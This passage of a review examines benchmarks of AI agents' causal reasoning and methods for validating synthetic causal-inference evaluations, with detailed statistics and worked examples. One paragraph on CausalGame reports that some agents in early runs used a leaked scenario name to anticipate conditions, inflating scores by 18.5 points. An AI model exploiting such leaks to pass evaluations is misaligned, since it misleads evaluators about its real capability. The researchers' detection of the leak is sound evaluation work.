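In ACED-QUERY, the other half of the benchmark, the agent is told which effect or decision matters, but it still has to request data and has four turns. On the basic questions, such as whether one variable affects another, nine of 17 models got at least 96% right in at least one set-up. The main set has 70 harder tasks, in which the agent must list all causes or effects, or make a decision under constraints. Opus 5.5 got 94% of these right, Claude Sonnet 5.5 91% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90%, each in its best set-up. A script that used its queries on the comparison named in the question got 96%.

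Gemini is the clearest case of an agent that can make a comparison someone has specified but can't work out which comparisons to make. It scored at least 96% on the basic questions in all three set-ups with data access, but almost never repaired a system. Astra showed the opposite contrast, with weak answers and strong repairs, but this is less convincing because its answers depended heavily on the set-up. It scored 62% on the basic questions with separate stages for planning, analysis and interpretation, and 94% when a single prompt let it write code and decide for itself how to proceed. The same change raised its score on the main set from 41% to 77%.

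Some of Gemini's drop could come from differences between the two halves other than the wording of the task. ACED-QUERY has no hidden variables and only categorical data, so the agent never has to find a dose.

For ACED-QUERY, Chen and colleagues traced failures by having a language model judge whether each turn had produced adequate evidence for the right answer. Without a turn limit, agents that reached such evidence answered correctly 91% of the time. Yet about a third of all wrong answers came after the agent had reached it. Both figures can hold because most attempts reach adequate evidence. For example, if 800 of 1,000 attempts reach it, 9% of those (72) still end in a wrong answer, and those 72 could be about a third of roughly 200 wrong answers overall. The model agreed with a human annotator on only 85% of 48 turns, so some apparent cases of ignored evidence may be labelling errors.

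### Experiments that don't isolate a cause

Causal Discovery Bench gives agents a narrower task, which makes their mistakes easier to classify. The agent has to find the direct causes of an outcome from the data it buys and estimate their effects. Liu and colleagues published the benchmark in November 2026 with results from 13 models and 6,727 attempts.

Suppose that X affects Y only through M, with M = 2X and Y = 3M, each plus noise. An experiment that raises X by 1 raises Y by 6 on average, but it doesn't show whether the effect is direct. An agent can check this in two ways. It can change X while holding M fixed and see that Y doesn't change on average. Or it can collect ordinary observations and regress Y on both X and M, which gives X a coefficient of about 0. The second method is reliable only because every variable in this benchmark is observable.

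For each wrong answer about a variable, Liu and colleagues looked for the first step that went wrong. The agent might never have experimented on the variable, experimented without holding the others fixed, or used too few rows. These three experimental design failures accounted for 94.4% of the errors in worlds with linear effects and 84.5% in worlds with curved ones. Only a small share of errors came from misreading a decisive result.

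That 94.4% depends heavily on a choice in the method. The classification ignores the observations that agents bought, so an agent that could have answered by regression still counts as having no evidence. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues ran the regressions themselves on the rows each agent had bought, and reclassified an error as a failure to use the evidence whenever their regression gave the right answer. This covers the 3,643 errors in linear worlds for which they still had the rows:

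| First step that failed | Counting experiments only | Also counting regression |
|---|---|---|
| Never experimented on the variable | 62.3% | 19.2% |
| Experimented without isolating its effect | 20.5% | 1.0% |
| Used too few rows | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Had the evidence but didn't draw the right answer from it | 2.4% | 65.0% |
| Submitted with the question still unresolved | 3.6% | 3.6% |

By the second count, failures in experimental design cause less than a third of the errors. The agents usually had enough data but didn't run the analysis that would have answered the question. The second column is an upper limit, because it is calculated as if the agents had run regressions that they didn't run. Still, teaching such an agent to adjust for other variables might help as much as teaching it to design experiments.

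The figures also mostly reflect one model's errors. Among models with at least 20 classified errors in linear worlds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 2,876 of the 3,091 errors.

Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by collecting the data for the agent. They gave Sonnet 4.6 one observational dataset and one experiment for every candidate cause in 15 worlds. It identified exactly the right causes in 14 worlds when the experiments held the other variables fixed, and in 9 when they didn't. Only the quality of the evidence changed, so the result supports the claim that the model interprets good evidence better than it gathers it. But the sample is small, and a difference of five worlds out of 15 can't produce a p-value below 0.06 in a paired test.

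Some of these errors wouldn't matter to someone choosing an action. In the example, naming X as a direct cause is wrong, but raising X does raise Y by 6, and the uncontrolled experiment measures that effect correctly. Uncontrolled experiments caused 44% of the errors in graphs where variables act through others, and 1% in other graphs. An agent that made only this kind of mistake could score badly here and still choose beneficial actions.

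### What helps agents experiment

The 125-fold budget increase described earlier changed the type of error agents made. In linear worlds without tools, 90% of errors at the lowest budget came from failing to test variables at all. At the highest budget, agents tested every variable, and 81% of the remaining errors came from uncontrolled experiments, though only 16 errors were left to classify. In worlds with curved effects, a larger budget also improved the experiments, raising the median number of controlled ones from 4 to 14 per attempt. The agents' share of exact answers rose from 10% to 73%, while a scripted solver's share on the same worlds rose from 82% to 97%.

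Four basic statistical tools at the lowest budget improved accuracy more than the 125-fold budget increase did without tools, because they let the agent learn more from observations that used little of the budget. Tools for checking a causal graph made no difference, and Liu and colleagues suggest this was because the agent had no graph worth checking by then. Adding tools can also distract the agent. In the curved worlds, one curve-fitting tool reduced the median error from 0.094 to 0.076, but with all 16 tools available the error was 0.102.

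Three models that had never run controlled experiments on their own ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per attempt when given a written five-step procedure. With it, they found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without the procedure and got every case right. Liu and colleagues conclude that a prompt can install the behavior but not the capability. Their results make this less clear-cut, since the other two models that ran controlled experiments unprompted got only 60% and 53% of cases right, less than two of the three prompted models.

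Neither newer nor larger models were always better. On a harder set, Gemini 3.8 Flash identified exactly the right causes in 10 of 11 worlds, while the older but larger Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 4 of 11, although the two were tested on different worlds. When effects were curved, Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the lowest error of any model, just behind Astra.

The *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (September 2026), in which agents work out a complete causal graph, tested older models with very little data and found a larger gap between agents and a script. The script, a classical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing experiments, got 67% of the arrows it drew right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 35% right and GPT-5.4 got 36%, about the same as random guessing (35%). Sonnet did slightly worse overall when it could experiment than when it only saw observations.

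### Good designs without good explanations

The drone benchmark CausalGame is harder for agents because its 14 scenarios combine hidden confounders, noisy measurements and selection bias. The selection bias arises because the agent learns about damage only from the drones that return. Chen and colleagues, a different team from ACED's, published the benchmark in July 2026 with results for 30 models.

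In six of the scenarios, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone, so the best design leaves the antenna unprotected and lets a storm destroy it. But in the historical records, drones with better-protected antennas tend to survive more often, so an agent that relies on the records will reinforce the antenna.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, achieved an average survival rate of 68.0%. The best possible designs achieve 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario, and the unchanged starting design achieves 49%. If the optimum is about 82%, Opus achieved 58% of the possible improvement over the starting design. Giving models more computation for reasoning didn't help consistently. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its normal reasoning setting and 65.4% at its highest.

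It is hard to say how much of the remaining gap comes from poor reasoning. The optimum assumes that the designer knows the equations, while an agent has only 200 test drones. Telling a design with 68% survival from one with 82% takes about 146 drones per design, or 292 in total, for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. So an agent can't find the best design by trial and error alone, and would have to learn from the damage reports or reason about the mechanism. Chen and colleagues compare the models with random and fixed designs, but not with a competent script that has the same 200 drones, so nobody knows what score is realistically attainable.

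The effect of selection is easier to measure. Agents averaged 72.5% in scenarios where the history was a balanced sample and 63.8% in scenarios with selection. This difference of 8.7 points is about half the gap between 63.8% and an optimum of 82%.

Agents also had to write a report on why their design works. Three language models graded the reports and gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5–7% of attempts. In the scenarios where electromagnetic interference is the hidden cause, two attempts came close to the optimum, but both scored zero for their explanation. The rate was much higher in ACED, where 55% of the working repairs came with an adequate explanation. However, ACED requires specific items that a program can check, while the drone agents used older models and had to decide what a free-form report should contain. The three graders also agreed only moderately on the causal criteria,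 with a reliability of 0.61 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect.

Designs held up better when they came with a correct explanation. Among attempts with 75–85% survival in the test flights, those with good causal reasoning did 3 points better in the final evaluation than in the test flights, and the others did 4.5 points worse. A drop like that is expected when an agent picks the best result from several small batches, because the best result is likely to be partly luck.

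The sequence of designs is evidence that doesn't depend on any grader. In about 10% of 504 attempts at the antenna scenarios, the agent tried a suitably weak antenna and later submitted a strong one. Opus 4.5 once saw 70% survival with the antenna's protection at 5, then submitted a design with protection at 10. It may have abandoned a good design because of noise, rather than because it failed to learn from the result. Batches average 20 drones if the agent uses all ten deployments, so the standard error on 70% survival is 10 points.

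In early runs, some agents learned about the scenario from its name, which the simulator's interface returned. One name revealed that conditions would shift between the test flights and the final evaluation, and DeepSeek V4 Pro drew that conclusion from it. Chen and colleagues removed the name before collecting their main results. Survival averaged 18.5 points higher in attempts where agents repeated the hidden name in their reports than in attempts after the removal. Without reading the logs, they might have mistaken the leak's effect for causal skill.

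### Answering from records alone

CausalDS tests models on written scenes with data but no experiments. Leban and colleagues ran twelve agents three times on each of two exams. The pass rates below cover questions with a discrete answer, including those where the right answer is that the data can't settle the question. The last column shows the share of these questions on the harder exam that a model passed in all three runs.

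| Model | Realistic exam | Harder exam | Harder exam, all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% | 86.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 83.9% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 65.2% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 64.5% | 57.7% |

Fable scored low on the realistic exam partly because its provider's safety filter blocked some of the tasks. Leban and colleagues built the harder exam without scenes that triggered the filter.

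The most common reasoning error on both exams was to claim that an effect can be identified from the data when it can't. Some models that answered nearly every identifiable question correctly still recognised only about half of the unidentifiable ones. A model can therefore calculate well and still be unreliable in the cases where acting on the records is dangerous.

Even Astra, which seldom makes this error, was only fourth overall on the harder exam, because its uncertainty intervals were poor. All the models' 95% intervals missed the true effect too often. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was good but the interval was too narrow. Narrow intervals could cause false executions under a rule like Rovai's, which allows an action if the lower bound on its effect is at least zero. Suppose an estimate is +0.3 and its true standard error is 0.25. The lower bound is about −0.1, so the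 rule blocks the action. An agent that puts the standard error at 0.1 gets a lower bound of about +0.14 and carries out the action.

### Causal reasoning, search, statistics or memory

The results fit the idea that current agents are better at interpreting a well-chosen comparison than at choosing one. Sonnet 4.6 did well with controlled data it hadn't collected, and Gemini did well when the question named the comparison. Astra is a partial exception, since it usually tested the right lever in ACED and found every cause in one of Liu's panels.

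Agents may fail for reasons other than poor causal reasoning. Chen and colleagues say their milestones can't separate causal reasoning from statistics or search. Memory explains some of Astra's failures but few of Sol's. Search matters too. Opus repaired 38% of the worlds where it had to move a lever against the correlation, and 37% of those where it had to find a dose between the extremes. The dose problem would exist even without confounding. Noise may explain some of the drone results, but it can't be the main problem in most ACED worlds, because the scripts repair many of them with the same number of units.

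ACED's realistic but uninformative names are a further possibility, since they can mislead an agent but not a script.

Because the SCM is known, an evaluator can test these explanations one at a time by giving the agent the right result for one step and leaving the other steps to it. The evaluator could name the lever but not the dose, or raise each batch from 400 to 40,000 units so that noise hardly matters. Naming the lever should help Gemma 4 31B, which tested one on its own in only 35% of worlds, and do little for Astra, which did so in 94%. To isolate the effect of confounding, the evaluator could set the confounder's coefficients to zero and rerun the same worlds with the same levers, doses and budget. An agent that still failed as often would have a problem with search or statistics rather than with causal reasoning.

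## Checking whether a result holds outside the planted model

An evaluator can change anything in an artificial world because somebody wrote all of it, but the main objection to such tests is that the world contains only what its author thought to include. Suppose that engineers tend to add database indexes shortly before a hardware upgrade, which makes the indexes look more effective than they are. If the simulator's author never thought of upgrades, a system that would be fooled by them in practice can still get full marks.

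### Authors who write their own exam

The author's choices can also favor a particular method. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2026) describes how this happens without dishonesty. People who propose a new statistical method usually also design the simulation that compares it with older ones. They choose the equations, know their own software better than their rivals', decide what to do when a method returns no answer, and select which results to report. The paper quotes the statistician Bradley Efron, who said it is "easy to inadvertently cheat by choosing favorable examples".

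Rovai wrote both CIVeX and the benchmark on which it does well, and the benchmark closely suits the method. CIVeX estimates effects by linear regression, and the benchmark's outcomes are linear. The benchmark also supplies a correct graph and free experiments. CIVeX beat refusing everything under all 20 combinations of scoring weights that Rovai tested, but changing the weights only changes how much each mistake counts and leaves the model that generates the data the same.

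Bartoš and colleagues want the simulations that test a method to be written by people other than its developers. They built a prototype for testing methods that correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer significant results. It combines four sets of simulations from earlier papers, and anyone can run a new method on all of them. One recent method, p-uniform*, performed much like similar methods on two of the sets but erratically on the other two, apparently because some of the simulated literatures contained few or no non-significant results. Its developers had already noted this weakness, but testing on only the first two sets would not have revealed it.

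### Changing only the outcome equation

A single equation can decide which method wins. In Jennifer Hill's IHDP data, the features of the 747 children are real, but the outcomes are simulated. Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, asked why a neural network called TARNet had beaten a popular method called causal forest by a wide margin on these data. (CATE is the average effect among people with the same recorded features.)

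If s is a weighted sum of a child's features, the average outcomes are roughly

$$\text{without the programme: } e^{s} \qquad\qquad \text{with the programme: } s - \omega$$

Hill chose the constant ω in each run so that the average effect on the treated children was 4. The effect on a child is s − ω − e^s, which is no simpler than the outcomes. TARNet estimates the two outcomes and subtracts one from the other, while causal forest estimates the difference directly. Direct estimation helps most when the effect is simpler than the outcomes, so these equations put causal forest at a disadvantage. Forests also fit the steep end of an exponential curve poorly.

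Curth and van der Schaar then added e^s to the outcome with the programme, which makes the effect s − ω, linear in s. They left the children's features and treatments the same, but causal forest now performed best throughout, and the change reversed almost all the earlier conclusions about which method was better.

Even with the original equations, the average error was misleading. The spread of effects between children ranged from 0.04 to 51.51 across 100 runs, and the few runs with enormous spreads dominated the average. In runs where effects varied little, the forests did better than the neural networks.

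These rankings are based on errors in estimated effects. Rankings based on wrong decisions might be more stable, but they also depend on the benchmark author's choices. In Rovai's benchmark, changing the strength of the hidden confounder moved PolicyGate from a tie with the oracle to last place.

### A simulator can match the data and miss the effect

One remedy is to fit the equations to real data. In *RealCause*, Neal, Huang and Raghupathi (2020) train neural networks to imitate how people's features influenced who got a treatment, and how features and treatment together influenced the outcome. The resulting simulator takes a real person's features, samples whether that person is treated, and generates outcomes with and without treatment. The evaluator therefore knows the treatment's effect, and can also make it larger or more uniform, or make treated and untreated people less comparable.

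Neal and colleagues used statistical tests to compare the simulated data with the real data. The tests mostly found no difference, although two clearly did on one version of Robert LaLonde's job-training data. For IHDP, the fitted simulator had an average effect of 4.19, compared with the known original effect of 4.02.

Poinsot and colleagues reran this with different random seeds and with other simulated versions of the IHDP outcomes:

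| What varied | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original run) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 20 random seeds, same version | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| 100 versions, same seed | 0.95 | 9.45 |

They also trained 20 simulators on each of the 100 versions. The average error was below 0.5 in half of the versions and above 1 in about a fifth of them. In the worst version it was 6.2, although the true effect was only −0.6.

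These errors show that a simulator trained to imitate a dataset can have a very different treatment effect from the world that produced the data. The simulator's answer key is still correct, because the evaluator can compute the effect in the simulated world. But an error ten times the size of the effect could easily make a treatment that is harmful in the original world beneficial in the simulated one. Even in the original run, the simulator's effects for individual children were much less accurate, with a root-mean-square error of 51.5. Neal and colleagues attribute this to a training set of only 374 children.

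Selecting the most realistic simulators didn't help much either. Poinsot and colleagues compared all the simulators for each version with those that passed a realism check, and the errors differed significantly in only 1 of 100 versions. Chance alone would normally produce about five. (The comparison is weak, though, because there were only 20 simulators per version and the ones that passed were also part of the full group.)

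The drug example shows why realism isn't enough. If RealCause were fitted to the 1,000 patient files, which don't record who was robust, it would treat the whole gap of 1.4 points as the drug's effect. This is because it assumes that the recorded features are the only confounders. The simulated files could look exactly like the real ones, but the answer key would list a harmful drug as the right choice.

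Parikh, Varjao and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Causal Inference Methods*, also let the evaluator specify hidden confounding. Their program, Credence, looks for a simulator that matches the data while keeping the effect and the confounding close to chosen values. The patient files fit both an effect of −1 with a bias of 2.4 and an effect of +1.4 with no bias. The evaluator could use Credence to simulate both cases and test a system in each. Credence can't determine which case is real, and Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that its assessments are only as good as the user's assumptions.

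Parikh and colleagues checked Credence against two studies that have both randomised and observational data, using versions of Credence with the effect and the hidden confounding set to zero. For LaLonde's data, Credence ranked the estimation methods much as the trial did, except on how variable they were. This is only weak support, because the methods' average errors were very similar. For Project STAR, an experiment on class sizes in Tennessee, Credence predicted negligible bias for most methods, but their estimates from the real observational data differed significantly from the experimental result. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the experiment may not have been representative of other schools. Hidden confounding, which they had set to zero in Credence, could also explain the gap.

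### Breaking the assumptions on purpose

Poinsot and colleagues still think synthetic tests are indispensable, partly because only a synthetic world lets a researcher change one condition while holding everything else fixed. They also point out that fitting a simulator to real data itself relies on a causal method, which researchers should first test in worlds where the truth is known.

They object mainly to untracked bias, so they ask researchers to state which causal models they used, which questions they asked, what data they gave the method, how they generated the examples, and how often each kind of example came up. Papers often omit the last two, though these can determine the average score. For example, Rovai gives the coefficient ranges only in the benchmark's code, so a reader of the paper can't tell how many harmful actions have effects just below zero.

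Researchers should also test methods where their assumptions fail. Poinsot and colleagues did this with CausalNF, a neural method for "what if" questions. It assumes that the equations are smooth and that one can work backwards from a result to the noise behind it. They first changed the noise so that several values led to the same result. The error stayed between 0.06 and 0.13, no worse than the original 0.13 in any meaningful way. (The altered noise also varied less, which may have made the task easier.)

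They then trained CausalNF on two models that generate identical data but give different answers to "what if" questions. It always learned the same one, so its error was 0.16 when that model was the true one and 0.58 when the other was. With two ambiguous equations instead of one, the errors were 0.15 and 1.04. The theory shows only that no method can distinguish such models using the data alone, while the experiment also showed which one CausalNF would learn.

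They recommend starting with a simple world and adding one difficulty at a time, such as a hidden confounder, selection, a small sample or a wrong causal graph, so that the results stay interpretable. They also recommend more real experiments, to catch difficulties that nobody thought to simulate.

### What each kind of realism costs

An evaluator can bring in real data in several ways, which differ in what remains invented:

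| Design | What is real | What is invented | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated outcomes on real records | People's features, sometimes their treatments | The outcomes | Each person's |
| Simulator fitted to real data | The patterns it imitates | What causes those patterns | Each simulated person's |
| Confounded sample from a trial | Features and outcomes | How people came to be in the sample | The average, with an error bar |
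| Observational records plus a trial | Everything | Nothing | The average, with an error bar |

Some designs combine real data with invented parts. For *ADCB*, Kinyanjui and Johansson (2021) fitted a simulator to data on 870 people from a study of Alzheimer's disease, and kept the drugs' average effects realistic by taking them from published trials. The data contained little about treatments, so they had to invent the doctors' prescribing habits. They also invented a difference between patients, making each drug work better for one of two disease subtypes. For example, if the subtypes are equally common, the average benefit is 3 points and the ratio between their benefits is 2, then one subtype gains 2 points and the other gains 4. Because the ratio is always positive, no drug can help one subtype and harm the other, so the simulator can't test whether a system detects such hidden harm.

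Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen (2020), in *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods*, start from a randomised trial and discard some of the patients. For each patient, the evaluator draws a treatment at random, with probabilities that mimic biased doctors, say an 80% chance of the drug for robust patients and 20% for frail ones. The patient stays in the sample if the draw matches the treatment they received in the trial. The remaining records are confounded, but their outcomes are real. Deleting the column for robustness then hides the confounder, and the full trial still supplies the average effect. If the trial treated half of its patients, this procedure discards half of all patients on average, however strong the confounding is.

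Keith, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation*, found a flaw in this procedure, which is that it can change the mix of patients. Take a trial in which half of the patients are robust and 80% of all patients got the drug. The procedure keeps 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the robust patients but only 32% of the frail ones. If the drug adds 1 point for robust patients and takes 2 points from frail ones, its average effect is −0.5 in the trial and 0.68 × 1 − 0.32 × 2 = +0.04 in the sample. A system that adjusted perfectly for robustness would recommend the drug, and the evaluator would mark it wrong. (In a trial that treated exactly half of its patients, the procedure keeps half of each group and the problem disappears.)

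The method keeps each patient with a probability proportional to how likely their treatment was under the biased doctors, divided by how likely it was in the trial. The resulting sample has the same mix of patients as the trial, but it can be smaller. In this example, the method keeps 25% of the patients, while the simpler procedure keeps 50%. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) reports losing half of its records this way.

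Trials aren't typical of all decisions, because researchers run them where they can assign the treatment, measure the outcome easily and expect an effect. Gentzel and colleagues reply that the size of the effect doesn't have to carry over to other settings, as long as the methods' performance does. But when they compared seven methods on 37 datasets from trials, simulators, computer systems and real records with simulated outcomes, performance differed notably between these sources, which gives some reason to doubt that it carries over.

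A bigger problem for testing decisions is that a trial of one drug gives only one yes-or-no answer, about the average patient. Matching the 1,890 decisions in Rovai's benchmark would take 1,890 trials, or subgroups too small to give clear answers. Some trial estimates are also too imprecise to settle a decision. Parikh and colleagues give the average effect of LaLonde's job-training programme as $886 in earnings, with a standard error of $277. If the programme cost $800 per person, we couldn't tell from the trial whether it was worthwhile.

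Pairing a trial with observational records of the same action is the most realistic design, because the confounding is real too. But such pairs are rare, and the comparison group may come from a different population, as may have happened with Project STAR. Keith and colleagues also note that LaLonde adjusted for only four variables, and that a Facebook study with 3,700 variables used data other researchers can't get.

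### CIVeX outside its own benchmark

Rovai tested CIVeX on three datasets from outside the benchmark, but the results don't support the paper's conclusion that CIVeX's record of no false executions transfers to real production logs.

On IHDP, CIVeX decided whether to treat each child in ten simulated versions of the data. Most of the children benefit, so the natural baseline is to treat everyone:

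| Method | Harmful treatments | Beneficial treatments withheld | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 487 | 0 | 93.5% | 4.70 |
| CIVeX without experiments | 10 | about 390 | 94.7% | 6.13 |
| CIVeX | 10 | fewer than 10 | 99.8% | 6.51 |

The version without experiments avoids 477 of the 487 harmful treatments, an achievement not reflected in its accuracy, which is only slightly higher than that of treating everyone. Rovai's full version then recovers nearly all the missed benefits, but its "experiment" looks up the true effect on the individual child, which no trial could measure. By the published rules, CIVeX shouldn't have requested experiments here. The graph has 25 recorded confounders and no hidden ones, so the effect is identifiable.

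IHDP therefore tests whether CIVeX can find the few children whom the treatment harms when all confounders are observed. It doesn't test how CIVeX handles hidden confounding that reverses the association. A rule that followed the raw association in these data would treat everyone.

The second dataset, Open Bandit, contains the fashion-shop records, in which a product counts as safe if its click rate in random displays is above average. The shop also used an algorithm to choose products for some customers, and the random displays provide a comparison for those records. Rovai used a small release with 80 products, of which 48 had enough random displays.

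CIVeX made no false executions and was right about 27 of the 48 products (56.2%). A simple rule based on the click rates in the algorithm's records was also right about 27. The rule recommended 8 safe products and 8 unsafe ones, so its other 19 correct answers must have been rejections of unsafe products. That makes 27 unsafe products in total. CIVeX avoided all of them, which accounts for all its correct answers. It therefore can't have recommended any safe products, and a system that refused everything would have got the same result.

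The answer key may be unreliable too. With 10,000 random displays and 80 products, each product appeared about 125 times. If customers click on 0.5% of displays, a plausible rate for an online shop, a product would get 0.6 clicks on average, so one accidental click could determine whether it counts as safe.

The third check uses LaLonde's data and consists of one decision. CIVeX estimated that the job-training programme raised earnings by $1,676, with a lower bound of $626, and approved it. The benchmark figure is $1,794, which is based on a different selection of participants from the $886 figure. But Rovai ran CIVeX on the randomised trial, which has no confounding to remove. A rule that approved everything would also have been right. A harder test would replace the trial's control group with people from a general survey, as Parikh and colleagues did.

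Rovai says the artificial benchmark doesn't match any particular production system, and proposes a case study with real workflow records and paired experiments as a next step.

### What it takes to claim that a result transfers

The claim that CIVeX is safe under confounding is too broad to check. A company that wants to use CIVeX to approve database indexes, for example, should first specify which databases and outcomes are involved, how often proposed indexes do harm, who will draw the causal graph, and what an experiment costs.

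The company can then build artificial worlds that resemble this setting and vary the assumptions most likely to be wrong. Parikh and colleagues suggest choosing the strength of the hidden confounding by leaving out a recorded variable and measuring how far the estimate moves. If leaving out query volume shifts the estimated saving by 0.8 milliseconds and a typical index saves 3 milliseconds, a hidden variable of similar strength would rarely reverse the sign. A hidden variable could still be stronger than any recorded one, so the company should test larger biases too. It should also try curved relationships, graphs with a missing confounder, and effects that differ between tables. Ideally, somebody other than CIVeX's author would build these worlds.

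The next step is to check which rankings hold when conditions change. CIVeX beat refusing everything in both of Rovai's regimes, but it beat PolicyGate only under strong confounding. The company can therefore be more confident in the first comparison, though that could change if it penalizes experiments or leaves a confounder out of the graph.

Finally, the company needs some randomised data of its own. It could have CIVeX judge 400 proposed indexes, then toss a coin to decide which ones the engineers add, whatever the verdict. For the approved proposals, the difference between tables with and without the new index estimates the average benefit of CIVeX's approvals. For the rest, it estimates what the company would lose by following CIVeX's refusals. Gentzel and colleagues note that designers of recommendation systems already use randomised records to evaluate new decision rules.

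If CIVeX approved 200 of the proposals and savings varied between tables with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, the average benefit of the approved indexes would have a standard error of about 0.7 milliseconds. That is precise enough to confirm an average saving of 2.5 milliseconds, but the average wouldn't show whether one in twenty approved indexes did harm. The company could run this test only on actions it can undo, so the claim that CIVeX is safe for irreversible ones, such as deleting old logs, would still depend on the simulations.
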